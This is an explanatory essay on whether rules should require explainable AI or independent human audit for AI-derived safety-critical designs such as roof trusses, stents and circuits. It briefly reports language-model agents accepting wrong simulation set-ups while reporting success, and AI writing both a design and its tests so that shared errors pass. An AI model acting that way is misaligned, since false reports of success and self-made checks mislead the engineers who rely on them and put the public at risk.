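# Should engineering standards require explainable AI or independent human audit of AI-derived designs?

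## How safety-critical designs are approved, and where AI enters

A design is safety-critical when failure of the structure, machine or system it describes can kill or seriously injure people. Examples include designs for bridges, aircraft, pressure vessels, reactor controls and heart stents. Governments and the engineering professions developed their approval processes when people did all the designing, first by hand and later with software that ran calculations they set up. AI systems now propose shapes, size structural members, write calculations and run that software themselves. An AI-derived design is a design, or part of one, whose form, dimensions, calculations or code came from an AI system. Licensing boards, professional societies, regulators and legislators have to decide whether such a design needs an explanation, an audit by an independent human engineer, both, or nothing beyond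 the rules that apply to every design.

Any new rule would be added to a system that already works very well in some areas. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could take one flight every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The National Academies define safety as risk below the level that society tolerates, where risk combines the frequency and severity of harm. The tolerable level for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service.

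### From brief to approval

Suppose a school district in a US city wants a new gymnasium thirty metres wide with no columns in the middle. A structural engineer turns this into requirements for the roof, including its span, its own weight, the snow, wind and earthquake loads for the site, how far it may sag, and how long it must withstand a fire.

The engineer then chooses an arrangement, perhaps steel trusses every six metres, and works out the force in each member. For most structures a solver does the arithmetic. A solver is conventional software that computes stresses, flows or other physical behaviour from a model of the design, and somebody has to build the model. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) describes the manual work: engineers define the coordinates of the joints and which members connect them, then assign supports, materials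 and loads, a job that becomes slower and more error-prone as structures grow. With the solver's results in hand, the engineer makes the comparison on which modern US structural codes rest:

Σ γᵢQᵢ ≤ φR

Each Q is the effect of one load on a member, such as the compression that snow causes in a truss diagonal. The factor γ, usually above one, allows for loads worse than expected. R is the member's calculated strength, and φ, normally below one, allows for weak material or imperfect workmanship. The solver's result for the left side can only be as accurate as the engineer's model. If the engineer forgot that snow drifts against the taller wall next door, the result will leave out that load, however precise the arithmetic is.

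The results go into drawings and specifications. A licensed engineer seals these documents with a stamp and signature, taking legal responsibility for them. State law generally allows engineers to seal only work under their responsible charge, which is the duty to direct and control engineering work before sealing it. The school district applies for a permit, and the city's building department reviews the drawings against the building code. The depth of that review varies widely: one reviewer recalculates the critical members, while another confirms that the engineer used the right loads and clauses. After the city issues the permit, the steel fabricator produces its own detailed drawings, which the engineer reviews. Inspectors then check bolts and welds on site before the city gives permission to occupy the building.

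Manufactured products are approved differently, and usually without an engineer's seal because most US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from the licence requirement. An aviation authority certifies an aircraft type after the maker shows by analysis and testing that it complies. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews a coronary stent before anyone may sell it. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the government tests some of them afterwards. Engineers in these industries have traditionally followed what the National Academies call the V-model, in which they break requirements down into ever smaller parts of the design, then test from the parts back up to the whole, checking each level against its requirement. Errors found late cost far more to fix than errors caught in the requirements. In many sectors the maker also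 writes a safety case, a document setting out the evidence that safeguards will keep the product safe in the conditions it will meet.

AI can enter at any of these steps, including the first. NASA engineers use generative AI to break down a scientific need into requirements for individual parts, according to *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength*, an article in Engineers Australia's magazine *create*. The people who approve a design, however, mostly see finished documents, and a truss drawing does not show whether a person or an AI system chose the depth of the truss. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* that rule-makers could require a label on AI-engineered products for this reason.

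### Who can impose a rule

Several kinds of body could write a rule on AI-derived designs, and the penalty for ignoring it would depend on which of them did.

| Body | Instrument | What follows if an engineer or firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Statute | Fines, prosecution, a ban on sale or use |
| Regulator or building authority | Regulation, building code, permit, certificate | No approval, or an order to stop work |
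| Standards organisation | Technical standard | Nothing directly, until a law, regulator or contract adopts the standard |
| Licensing board | Rules of practice under a licensing law | Reprimand, fine, suspension or loss of licence |
| Professional society | Code of ethics, guidance | Loss of membership; a court may also treat the guidance as evidence of good practice |
| Client or insurer | Contract or policy terms | Refusal to pay, a claim for damages, loss of cover |

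A technical standard gains the force of law when a government adopts it. The International Code Council, a private organisation, publishes the model building code that most US jurisdictions use and revises it every three years. States and cities adopt the code, often with amendments. It refers to standards on loads and on steel from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) and the American Institute of Steel Construction. A requirement written by a volunteer committee can therefore bind a building's designer, but only some years later and only where the state or city has adopted it.

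In aviation, Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites DO-330, a standard from the industry body RTCA on whether engineers can trust a software tool. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognised it in a 2017 advisory circular, which describes one acceptable way to satisfy the regulations, though an applicant may propose another. European product-safety law divides the work similarly. Göpfert and colleagues write that manufacturers must ensure compliance, market surveillance authorities monitor them, and standards help with the risk assessment.

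Contracts are the quickest way to require independent audits. A hospital or a state transport department could demand one for every AI-derived design in its next tender without waiting for any committee, but the requirement would apply only to that contract.

### Three ways AI produces designs

Engineers have used shape-generating optimisers longer than other AI design tools. The engineer specifies the space a part may occupy, where it attaches to other parts and the loads it must carry. The software then removes material where stress is low and wraps a surface around what remains. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has about sixty applications of the method, which it calls evolved structures. One is a bench that holds optical instruments on an earth-science mission. The new bench weighs about 600 g, down from 3.6 kg, and the software merged some ten parts into one, which a computer-controlled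 mill cuts from a single block of aluminium. Ryan McClelland, the research engineer behind the work, told *create* that the optimiser uses gradient descent, a stepwise mathematical search, and is not generative in the way that language models are. NASA checks the parts with vibration tests and finite-element modelling, in which a solver divides the part into many small pieces. McClelland writes in *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* that an experienced user can design a simple part with known requirements and validate it by finite-element modelling in as little as a day. Winn (2026), in *New AI “copilot” helps engineers design better structures*, describes a newer algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that shows the designer regions of the emerging structure for feedback while it is still generating them.

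Trained prediction models, often called surrogates, estimate what a solver would compute, in much less time. *Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogate Modeling using NVIDIA PhysicsNeMo on Mid-Sized SUV GM Dataset*, a recent paper from the vehicle engineers' society SAE International, describes a neural network trained on conventional flow-solver results for 102 variants of a car body at 38.89 metres per second (140 km/h). For a new shape, the network predicts the surface pressure and the surrounding flow, from which engineers estimate drag and lift. The surrogate evaluates shapes rather than generating them, and people use its predictions to choose between designs. Because it learns from examples, engineers would have to check its accuracy separately for a body quite unlike the 102. A wrong drag figure wastes fuel, but using the same technique to predict stresses in a wheel hub would be a safety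 matter.

Agents built on large language models write calculations, code or design files and run solvers to test them. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent to redesign, a small mesh tube that a surgeon expands inside an artery. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the computer model of the part and run fifteen simulations of about two hours each. It lowered the target measure, a high percentile of the strain in the stent's bends, by 32%, and the language-model calls cost 19 dollars. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, lowered the measure by about a tenth under the same simulation limit and then stopped improving. A person still wrote the simulation set-up, because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success. Tan used generative AI to write the program that defines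 the geometry of a wing-spar segment.

These techniques give a reviewer different material. An optimiser has a stated objective and a list of loads, and anyone with the same software can usually rerun it. A surrogate outputs numbers without reasons. A language-model agent can give many reasons for its designs. The stent agent, for example, submitted every candidate with its reasons and a prediction of the main results. It is harder to establish whether such reasons are the ones that produced the design, and the answer directly affects what a duty to explain would achieve.

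### AI that designs a product and AI that runs inside it

A car's braking system may contain a neural network that recognises pedestrians. The bracket that holds its camera may have been designed by an optimiser, but the bracket itself contains no AI. It is a fixed piece of metal, so engineers can calculate its strength and load it until it breaks, as they would with any other bracket. The neural network keeps making decisions on the road, in situations that nobody listed in advance. Software falls between the two, because a language model may write a controller's code without being part of the finished product. That code is still an AI-derived design.

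Many of the published rules that seem to address AI in engineering cover only the AI inside the product. The National Academies deal mainly with machine learning in products such as self-driving vehicles, avionics and medical imaging. According to Tan's review, aviation guidance mostly addresses AI applications and their machine-learning components. The European aviation regulator, EASA, classifies applications by how far they assist a human or share the work with one, and the industry's joint standard for machine-learning components, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. Göpfert and colleagues find a similar gap in the law. Product-safety law covers unsafe products but does not specify good practice during development, while AI regulation covers how AI systems are built and used, but not from the perspective of engineering design.

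Some safety standards already require evidence that a software tool is reliable, known as tool qualification, when engineers use its output without otherwise verifying it. Under DO-330, more evidence is required when an error in the tool could do more damage or when the software it supports is more critical. Because the requirement depends on whether anyone checks the output, it is a natural model for regulating AI design tools, though it was written for conventional software.

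### What "explainable" can mean

Suppose an AI system designs the gymnasium trusses and makes the diagonals near the walls heavier than those at mid-span. Someone who demands an explanation for this could be asking for any of three things.

A model explanation is an account of why the AI system gave that output. It might identify the inputs that most influenced the result, or trace the computation inside the network. A design rationale gives the reasons the truss should work: the snow and wind loads, the assumptions about the supports, the path by which the forces reach the walls, and the margins. Here the rationale is that diagonals carry the shear force, which is greatest near the supports under an even load, so the heavy diagonals belong there. An audit trail is the record of inputs, tool versions, steps and outputs from which another engineer could reconstruct the process.

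An engineer can have one of these without the others. An engineer can write the rationale for the truss without seeing inside a neural network, and Göpfert and colleagues base their proposal on this. They regard language models as too large and complex to be made fully transparent, so they ask for "explainable design" instead of explainable AI, meaning that the responsible people must understand the product well enough to judge its safety. Those people can then rely on their own understanding without having to trust the system that produced the design. Göpfert and colleagues also require the product to be tested, since human understanding is fallible too.

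A complete audit trail does not guarantee a correct design. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents run structural solvers and keep linked records of the model, its validation, the solver output and the final report. The researchers tested nine agent configurations on fifty standard tasks, three times each. With only generic guidance, the agents passed the check for a structural model on file in 87.0% of trials, but the model matched the reference structure in only 25.0%, and only 22.0% of trials passed every required check. The full system, which added specialised guidance for each type of structure, passed every check in 82.9% of trials. Such records let a reviewer find the step where an analysis went wrong, but someone still has to review them, and the paper leaves the results subject to professional verification.

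### A designer's own review and an independent audit

Every careful engineer reviews the work before sealing it, and AI has led some firms to formalise that review. Reid, writing in ASCE's magazine in late 2024, reported that the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti requires employees to check AI answers against non-AI sources, for example by doing a separate calculation. This is a designer's own review, done by people who chose the approach, wrote the prompts and have a deadline to meet.

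An independent audit is an examination of a design by a qualified engineer who took no part in producing it. Engineers also call it an independent check, peer review or proof checking. For the gymnasium, an engineer from outside the design team might build a new solver model from the drawings and compare its forces with those in the original model. The auditor can be a colleague of the designers or, for greater independence, work at a separate firm. A city's plan review may not be thorough enough to count as an independent audit.

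Adding a second AI system does not by itself make a review independent. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an open-source platform on which AI agents design chemical plants, the reviewing agents run on the same model as the designing agents, so their findings show only how well the model catches its own mistakes. The platform's automatic checks also miss some problems. They reported no errors when the researchers changed an ammonia plant's capacity without resizing the plant. Göpfert and colleagues would bar a design system from checking its own designs or altering its own requirements, because either would let it make an invalid design appear valid.

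### How widely engineers use AI, and what the codes contain

In a nationally representative online survey of US workers, the share of people in architecture and engineering occupations who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 29.8% in the third quarter of 2024 to 63.1% in the first quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026). The share dipped to 26.7% in early 2025 and jumped fifteen points in the latest quarter, so the trend is more reliable than any single quarter's figure. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), estimates that the technology saved 3.9% of working hours in these occupations in early 2026, or about an hour and a half in a forty-hour week. Across US occupations generally, the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread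 but shallow.

Industry surveys differ widely on AI use. Arup's *Architects and engineers relying daily on AI to design cities and infrastructure* reports that more than 80% of respondents used AI at least weekly. The engineering firm questioned over 5,000 people in ten countries, according to Building Design+Construction's *U.S. leads the world in AI for the built environment* (2025). A survey of 1,000 building professionals by the software firm Bluebeam, which ASCE (2025) covered six months later, found only 27% using AI in their operations. The Engineering Management Institute's *The Present & Future of Work in Engineering & Architecture* (2026) reports that 88% of some 300 respondents used AI at work and 21% used it daily. Part of the spread must come from definitions, since Arup's respondents included large-scale simulations and evolutionary algorithms among their AI tools. The figures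 also count an engineer who drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one who sizes trusses with it, and none gives the share of sealed calculations that an AI system wrote, which is what a rule-maker would most want to know.

AI-derived designs may become even harder to count because structural firms commonly rely on AI embedded in software they already own, according to *Structural engineering report explores the future of AI adoption workforce and teams*, from the US National Council of Structural Engineers Associations. An engineer could then produce an AI-derived design using a familiar program. Digital tools already feature in many reported safety problems. Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers reviewed more than 900 confidential safety reports and found that 43% involved digital processes and 22% involved calculation errors (Lockhart, 2026, *Digital reflections*). Those figures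 cover software in general and come from voluntary reports, so they do not measure how often AI causes errors.

Published design codes appear to contain few or no clauses on AI-derived designs, though this is hard to establish with certainty. *ChemE-as-Code* argues that current codes assume a person has taken responsibility for a design, and calls for new rules on who approves an AI agent's work, which records the approval must cite and which checks a certifying body will accept. Tan, and Göpfert and colleagues, describe guidance on other subjects. These are researchers' observations from chemical, aerospace and product engineering, not a clause-by-clause survey of the world's codes.

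There are four positions on what, if anything, the codes should add. Supporters of mandatory explanation would approve a safety-critical AI-derived design only once someone can show why it should work and, in stricter versions, why the AI system proposed it. Supporters of mandatory audit want a qualified human engineer from outside the design process to examine every such design, even if it comes with a convincing explanation. Defenders of existing professional responsibility argue that a special rule would add little, because the engineer who seals a design is already liable for all of it, whatever tool produced it. Others would ignore how a design was produced and judge it by calculation, physical test and, where possible, mathematical proof.

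## The case for requiring explanations

Every design works only within some range of conditions. Supporters of mandatory explanation argue that a reviewer who does not know why a design works cannot tell where that range ends. Tests cannot make up for this, because they cover only the conditions that someone chose to test.

One of the gymnasium's roof trusses, thirty metres long and six metres from the next, can serve as an example. Each square metre of roof carries one kilonewton of snow (the weight of about 100 kg), which comes to 6 kN per metre of truss. Suppose an engineer gives an optimiser a single snow load, spread evenly over the whole roof. The diagonals carry the shear force V. With w as the load per metre and L as the span, an even load produces:

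At the walls: V = wL/2 = 6 × 30 / 2 = 90 kN

At mid-span: V = 0

The central diagonals then carry almost no force, so the optimiser trims them to thin rods. The solver finds the truss strong enough, and a load test with sandbags laid evenly along it would give the same answer. Then the wind strips the snow from one half of the roof. The total load has halved, but the shear at mid-span has risen from zero to:

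V = wL/8 = 6 × 30 / 8 = 22.5 kN

Unequal loads on the two halves of the structure could buckle its thin central diagonals. A reviewer who knows the design rationale can predict this, because the diagonals can be thin only if the loads balance, and can check a case in which they do not. A reviewer who knows only that the design passed a test has no reason to pick that case over the many others. Ten conditions, such as snow depth, wind direction and temperature, at five levels each make 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million.

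A building department might well catch this mistake, since US load standards already require designers to check uneven snow on many roofs. Engineers based those requirements on long experience with ordinary roofs. The argument for requiring explanations is stronger for structural forms that lack such a history, because no committee has yet listed the dangerous cases.

The reasons behind a design also matter after approval. Twenty years later the school may want solar panels on the sunny half of the roof, which would add a permanent uneven load. An engineer who has the original rationale will know to check the central diagonals first.

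### Trust by performance and trust by understanding

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, make a similar argument about AI systems themselves. Under what they call trust by performance, an authority certifies a system because it did well in tests. They object that nobody then knows under what conditions the results hold or how the system will fail, that it may have hidden biases, and that it is hard to say who is liable after an accident. Trust by understanding keeps the tests and also requires checking whether the system's reasoning fits known physics. They compare this to a structural inspection, which covers a structure's condition as well as its record.

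One tool for such an examination is SHAP, which borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Suppose a surrogate predicts a peak stress of 120 megapascals in an average wheel hub and 180 in a new one with a thinner rim and a heavier load. With only the thinner rim, the prediction would be 150, and with only the heavier load, it would be 140. Changing the rim first adds 30, and changing it after the load adds 40, so SHAP credits the rim with the average, 35, and the load with the remaining 25. A reviewer can check whether these shares agree with mechanics. If most of the credit went to something that cannot affect stress, such as the order in which engineers numbered the hubs, the surrogate would have learned a coincidence in its training data and could fail on the next hub despite an excellent test score.

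Vinuesa and colleagues propose basing certification on three uses of such tools. Engineers would compare the explanations with conservation laws and other established physics, study how the explanations change in extreme conditions or outside the range of the training data, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. Their perspective article includes no experiment comparing the two kinds of certification. The closest thing to a practical result comes from AI systems that learn to control airflow, which did better when researchers rewarded them for weakening the physical mechanisms that cause drag than when they were rewarded for lowering drag itself. That is evidence that understanding improves performance, but it does not directly show that understanding improves safety.

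The article also concedes that a perfect model would need no explanation, though it calls that prospect utopian. It warns that explanations can be illusory, especially after-the-fact justifications that imitate human reasoning, and calls for researchers to validate the explanations too. Only experiments can settle whether explanations help reviewers catch more errors.

Vinuesa and colleagues focus mostly on AI that stays in use, for example in structural monitoring or aircraft. Their argument also applies directly to a surrogate model whose stress predictions replace a solver's. For a finished bracket or truss, engineers need to understand the object itself, and a design rationale may be enough.

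### Circuits that follow no familiar pattern

A rationale is easiest to find when a design resembles something engineers already know. Chip designers expect to lose this advantage with AI-derived designs. *Academia x Industry*, a 2026 position paper by Lee, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and two US universities, describes how reviewers check a circuit that a person designed. They trace the designer's reasons, compare the circuit with known arrangements and draw on years of experience recognising patterns. An AI agent rewarded only for correct function, or for low power, high speed and small area, is not rewarded for staying within patterns that people recognise. If it produces a working circuit that resembles nothing familiar, the usual review methods break down.

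The problem is more serious in chips than in most software, because nobody can patch the silicon after manufacture. Lee and colleagues report that students and designers sometimes cannot explain why an AI system's solution works. They also report many cases in which AI generated both a design and its tests, although engineers have long kept the two separate. If the AI misunderstood the specification, the same error could appear in both, and the tests would pass.

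The paper recommends that designers write more comprehensive checks for novel kinds of failure and supply summaries that explain and justify the AI system's decisions. It does not conclude that engineers should reject unfamiliar circuits. Looser constraints let an agent find arrangements that no human would have conceived, which is much of the point of using one. The paper gives no figures on how often unrecognisable circuits occur or whether they fail more often than familiar ones. Its narrower contribution to the case for explanation is to identify a method of review that engineers rely on every day, usually without writing it down, and a plausible way for AI to defeat it.

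### Models that people can read from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining an opaque model afterwards, because such an explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

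Explanations can also be too thin to be useful. Rudin shows heat maps of the parts of a photograph that a neural network used to identify a husky. The map of the evidence for "husky" looks much like the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the picture the network used, but little about how it used them.

Rudin's alternative is to build a model that people can read in the first place, such as a short list of rules or a simple score. Rudin argues that this need not reduce accuracy when the data's variables have a clear meaning, although many researchers assume it does. In the best-known example, from criminal justice, a model with three short rules, using only age, sex and number of previous offences, predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used. For some high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests that nobody should deploy an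 opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require developers of opaque models to report how well interpretable ones do on the same task.

Engineering has its own candidates for readable models. Vinuesa and colleagues describe symbolic regression, a family of methods that search for a simple equation that fits the data. From enough solver runs on evenly loaded beams, such a method ought to recover the textbook formula for the sag at mid-span:

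δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

Here E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. A reviewer can see at once that doubling the span multiplies the sag by sixteen. The formula also assumes the same load w along the whole beam, so the reviewer can see that it cannot be trusted when snow covers only one half. A neural network trained on the same runs might predict the sag just as well without revealing either fact.

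It is much less clear that interpretable models can do the harder jobs. Rudin's examples of equal accuracy come mainly from tables with a modest number of meaningful variables. Predicting the air pressure at every point on a car body is a different sort of problem, and no short list of rules can redesign a stent. Taken literally, Rudin's rule would permit a language-model agent for such work, because no interpretable model performs equally well. The rule would have more effect on surrogates. Vinuesa and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy in scientific work to get a simpler mechanism. An engineer who did the same with a stress prediction would need a larger safety margin to compensate.

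### North Carolina's guidelines for licensed engineers

Among licensing boards, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors has come close to imposing a duty to understand. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) mix obligations ("shall") with recommendations ("should"), and the difference matters to anyone who cites them as a model.

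| What the licensee is to do | Wording |
|---|---|
| Keep responsible charge of all the work, control it directly and oversee all data inputs | Shall |
| Be capable of reproducing the output independently of any AI program | Shall |
| Give AI systems only data that a licensee has verified | Shall |
| Ensure that AI results "can be fully understood, replicated, and, if necessary, reproduced" | Unclear: this is a bullet under a "shall" about input data |
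| Have full professional knowledge of the work and be able to answer questions about engineering decisions | Should |
| Keep detailed records of calculations, drawings, inputs and outputs | Should, though a later clause says the records "shall" support the claim of responsible charge |
| Avoid using AI on projects outside the licensee's established competence | Should, though the board's rules already forbid work outside it |

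The phrase about full understanding is the strongest in the document, but how far it binds engineers is the least certain. The duty to be able to reproduce the output is plainer, but its meaning depends on the design. An engineer could reproduce a table of truss forces with an ordinary solver, since the guidelines exclude only AI programs. The magnesium stent is harder, because no engineer working without AI would arrive at the same 1,650 or so values that the agent chose, though one could simulate the finished stent in about two hours and confirm the strain. The board does not say whether "reproducing the output" means confirming the result, which is possible for the stent, or arriving at the same design, which would rule out most of what makes optimisation useful.

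Even on the strict reading, the duty does not make explanation mandatory. The engineer must be *capable* of reproducing the work, but need not do so or submit a written rationale to anyone. The guidelines also do not require an explanation of the AI model. A disciplinary case would probably be decided under the underlying rule about responsible charge, and the engineer's records would be the main evidence. A board that wanted reviewers to see the reasons before construction would have to require engineers to file them.

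### The European proposal for aviation

EASA has gone further in working out what an explanation should contain, though mostly for AI that operates in aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with draft specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. The notice covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the assurance requirements depend on a system's effect on safety and its level of authority.

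In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarises the approach. Users, organisations and authorities should be able to tell what a system is meant to do, what it assumes, what it cannot do and what its results mean. How much explanation they need depends on where the system is used and how far safety relies on it.

EASA bases its rule-making on its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which treats explainability in two places. The section on AI assurance covers explainability during development and after operations, and the section on human factors covers it while the system is in use. A pilot might need a one-line reason within seconds, while an accident investigator would want the full record. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes FOR-DEC AI, a system that helps crews compare options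 during a flight. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, intends the crew to be able to trace the system's reasoning and leaves the decision to the pilot.

None of this is binding yet. According to Ryan, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is there to read an explanation during the operation, explanations given before and after it would matter more.

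The proposal has limited relevance to AI-derived designs. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from the agency, lists uses such as spotting other aircraft, inspecting airframes, resolving air traffic conflicts and assessing trainee pilots. It shows AI-based tools as a separate line of work from the rule-making. The rules could still apply to design organisations, because EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rule-making, lists them among the affected parties and the regulation on initial airworthiness among those to amend.

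For tools, however, EASA emphasises checking the output, much as existing tool-qualification standards do. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies what it produces. An aircraft maker that used AI to shape a wing bracket, then analysed and tested the bracket independently, might therefore never have to explain how the AI arrived at the shape. Supporters of mandatory explanation can cite EASA for the principle that explanations should suit their audience, but EASA's position offers little support for a duty to explain every AI-derived part.

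### What ten practitioners reported

Some engineers in regulated industries say they need explanations whether or not a rule demands them. For *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten software requirements engineers, recruited through LinkedIn, from fields including aerospace, cars, medical devices and energy. Each interview lasted 90 to 120 minutes. Seven of the engineers were using AI tools and three had given them up. The tools turned written requirements into software diagrams, which show, for example, the order in which a car's controller and brakes exchange messages. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa of about 0.76, where 1 is perfect).

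Nine of the ten complained of opaque outputs. One described diagrams that left out interactions between a braking system and the central controller, with no warning from the tool. Another, who worked on medical devices, found that a tool had assumed a default delay before an alert went to someone else. A telecoms engineer reported that manual checking extended a design phase from the planned two weeks to nearly six, and an industrial automation engineer said checking took longer than doing the work by hand would have. One team did not show AI-generated diagrams to outsiders because it could not explain them.

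Participants most wanted automatic source tracing, which would let an engineer click on a part of the diagram and see the sentence in the requirements that led to it. That would be closer to an audit trail than to a model explanation, since it links output to input without revealing the computation between them. It would also be fairly easy to require. Participants also wanted reasons given in the terms of their own industry's standards, because generic explanations did little to convince them.

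The study is weak evidence for a safety rule. It records what ten people said about their work. The researchers did not watch them at work, count errors or compare tools that explain their outputs with tools that do not. They asked about difficulties arising from unexplained outputs, which may have led participants to blame the missing explanation for problems with other causes. Several of the complaints are about wrong outputs rather than missing explanations. The missing brake interactions would have been just as dangerous with a fluent justification, and engineers found them by reviewing the diagrams themselves. The tools also date from 2025 or earlier and drew software diagrams, so the results may not apply to a current agent that sizes steel. The interviews do establish that when a tool gave no reasons or links to the requirements, these engineers had the extra work of reconstructing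 them, and some decided that the tool was not worth using.

### Engineers already use solvers they cannot follow

The first objection to requiring explanations is that engineers have relied on opaque software for decades. Few structural engineers could describe how their solver factorises a matrix with a million rows, and none could repeat the calculation by hand, yet building departments accept the results. If a solver needs no explanation, it is hard to see why an AI system should need one.

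One reply is that the engineer knows what problem the solver solves and which theory it uses. Developers test solvers on problems with known exact answers, and engineers can check a result without reading the code. On the evenly loaded truss, the upward forces at the two walls must add up to the total snow load, 90 + 90 = 6 × 30 = 180 kN. If they do not, something is wrong with the model of the truss or the program. When a language model proposes a truss, the engineer has no comparable theory for predicting what it should produce.

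A conventional solver normally gives the same answer to the same input. Lee and colleagues point out that AI models often do not, and that engineers have to build safeguards around them to recover the guarantees of conventional tools. This difference does not apply to every AI-derived design, since shape optimisers are usually repeatable too.

The most important difference is who supplies the idea. A solver evaluates a truss that an engineer has already conceived, and the engineer knows why the diagonals are there. When an AI system proposes the arrangement, possibly no one knows why. However, people accepted machine-made arrangements well before language models. Chip designers, for example, have long used conventional software to turn a logical description into a physical layout. They could accept these layouts partly because they had precise ways to check that the layout still performed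 the same logic.

The objection therefore carries weight against requiring an explanation of the AI system's inner workings, at least where engineers can check its output by established theory, but much less against requiring a design rationale. An engineer can trust the solver's matrix algebra without following it and still be expected to explain why the central diagonals are thin and what happens to them when the snow lies on only one side.

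## The case for requiring an independent human audit

An engineer can clearly explain the design of the gymnasium truss and still have forgotten that wind moves snow, because the explanation covers only the loads the engineer considered. Supporters of mandatory audit therefore want an independent auditor to examine every safety-critical AI-derived design before anyone builds it.

Designers are badly placed to find the loads they left out on their own. An engineer who gave the optimiser one uniform snow load will probably review the truss against the same load, and it will pass again. An auditor who starts from the drawings and the site has to draw up a new list of loads, and may well include drifting snow.

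A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that new list. Suppose 100 designs each contain one serious error, and the designers' own review catches 60 of them. If auditors catch 60% of the remaining 40, 16 errors survive. But if half of those 40 errors are missing loads and the auditors accept the designers' loads, they cannot find those 20. If they catch 60% of the other 20, they miss 8, so 28 errors survive in total. Even 16 is optimistic, since errors that one competent engineer overlooked are likely to be harder than average for the next to find.

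AI also makes checking a larger share of the work on a design. An engineer who sizes every member of a truss examines the truss along the way, whereas an AI system can deliver one that nobody has looked at closely. If a roof used to take 40 hours to design and 8 to check, checking was a sixth of the job. If AI cuts the design work to 4 hours, checking becomes two-thirds of the job, and it may take longer than before because the engineer didn't produce the design and knows it less well. A firm that wants to underbid its competitors will look to cut checking first. A legal duty to audit would stop firms from competing by skipping the audit.

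Pupils in a school cannot read the calculations for its roof, did not choose the engineer, and have no contract with anyone who worked on the building. If the roof falls, a court may award damages to their families, but an audit is meant to prevent the collapse. An auditor who signs a certificate also risks losing their own licence.

Another advantage of an audit over a duty to explain is that it works even when the AI system is opaque. An auditor can calculate the forces in a truss without knowing how the system arrived at the design. A design rationale still helps the auditor see which loads the designer considered and which are missing.

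### Four grades of independence

Professional bodies already recommend checks that resemble an audit. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) tells engineers to treat AI outputs as preliminary inputs that need verification, and warns that the reliability of generated content is hard to assess without independent checks. It also holds the engineer who signs personally responsible. Such advice calls for a second engineer only if the check must be independent of the engineer who used the AI, as well as of the AI itself.

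| The check is independent of | Example for the gymnasium | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | The designer recalculates the AI-derived truss with a conventional solver | The designer's own wrong assumptions, such as a missing snow load |
| The designer | A colleague who did not work on the roof builds a new solver model | Mistakes in the firm's shared templates and habits, and problems a colleague would rather not raise |
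| The firm | An engineer at another firm builds the model | Problems that the auditor plays down to keep a client |
| Whoever pays | A public authority chooses the outside engineer, and the law fixes the fee | Mistakes common to the whole profession or written into the design code |

An engineer from outside the design firm could audit a truss with the same language model that the designer used, and both engineers might make the same mistake. A rule for AI-derived designs would therefore have to require independence from the tool separately, because using an outside firm does not guarantee it.

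### "Independent checks" in NCEES Position Statement 6.10

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, adopted Position Statement 6.10 in 2025. The statement is the closest thing to a national American text on the subject. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors reproduced it in a mailing to its licensees, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026).

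Under the validation clause, licensees are to look critically at what an AI system produces and make "independent checks" that it is accurate and reliable before they use it. The licensees who used the AI perform the checks themselves, and the statement mentions no second engineer, outside firm or auditor. A structural engineer who uses an AI system to size the truss and then recalculates it with an ordinary solver has made a check independent of the AI, which appears to be enough to satisfy the clause.

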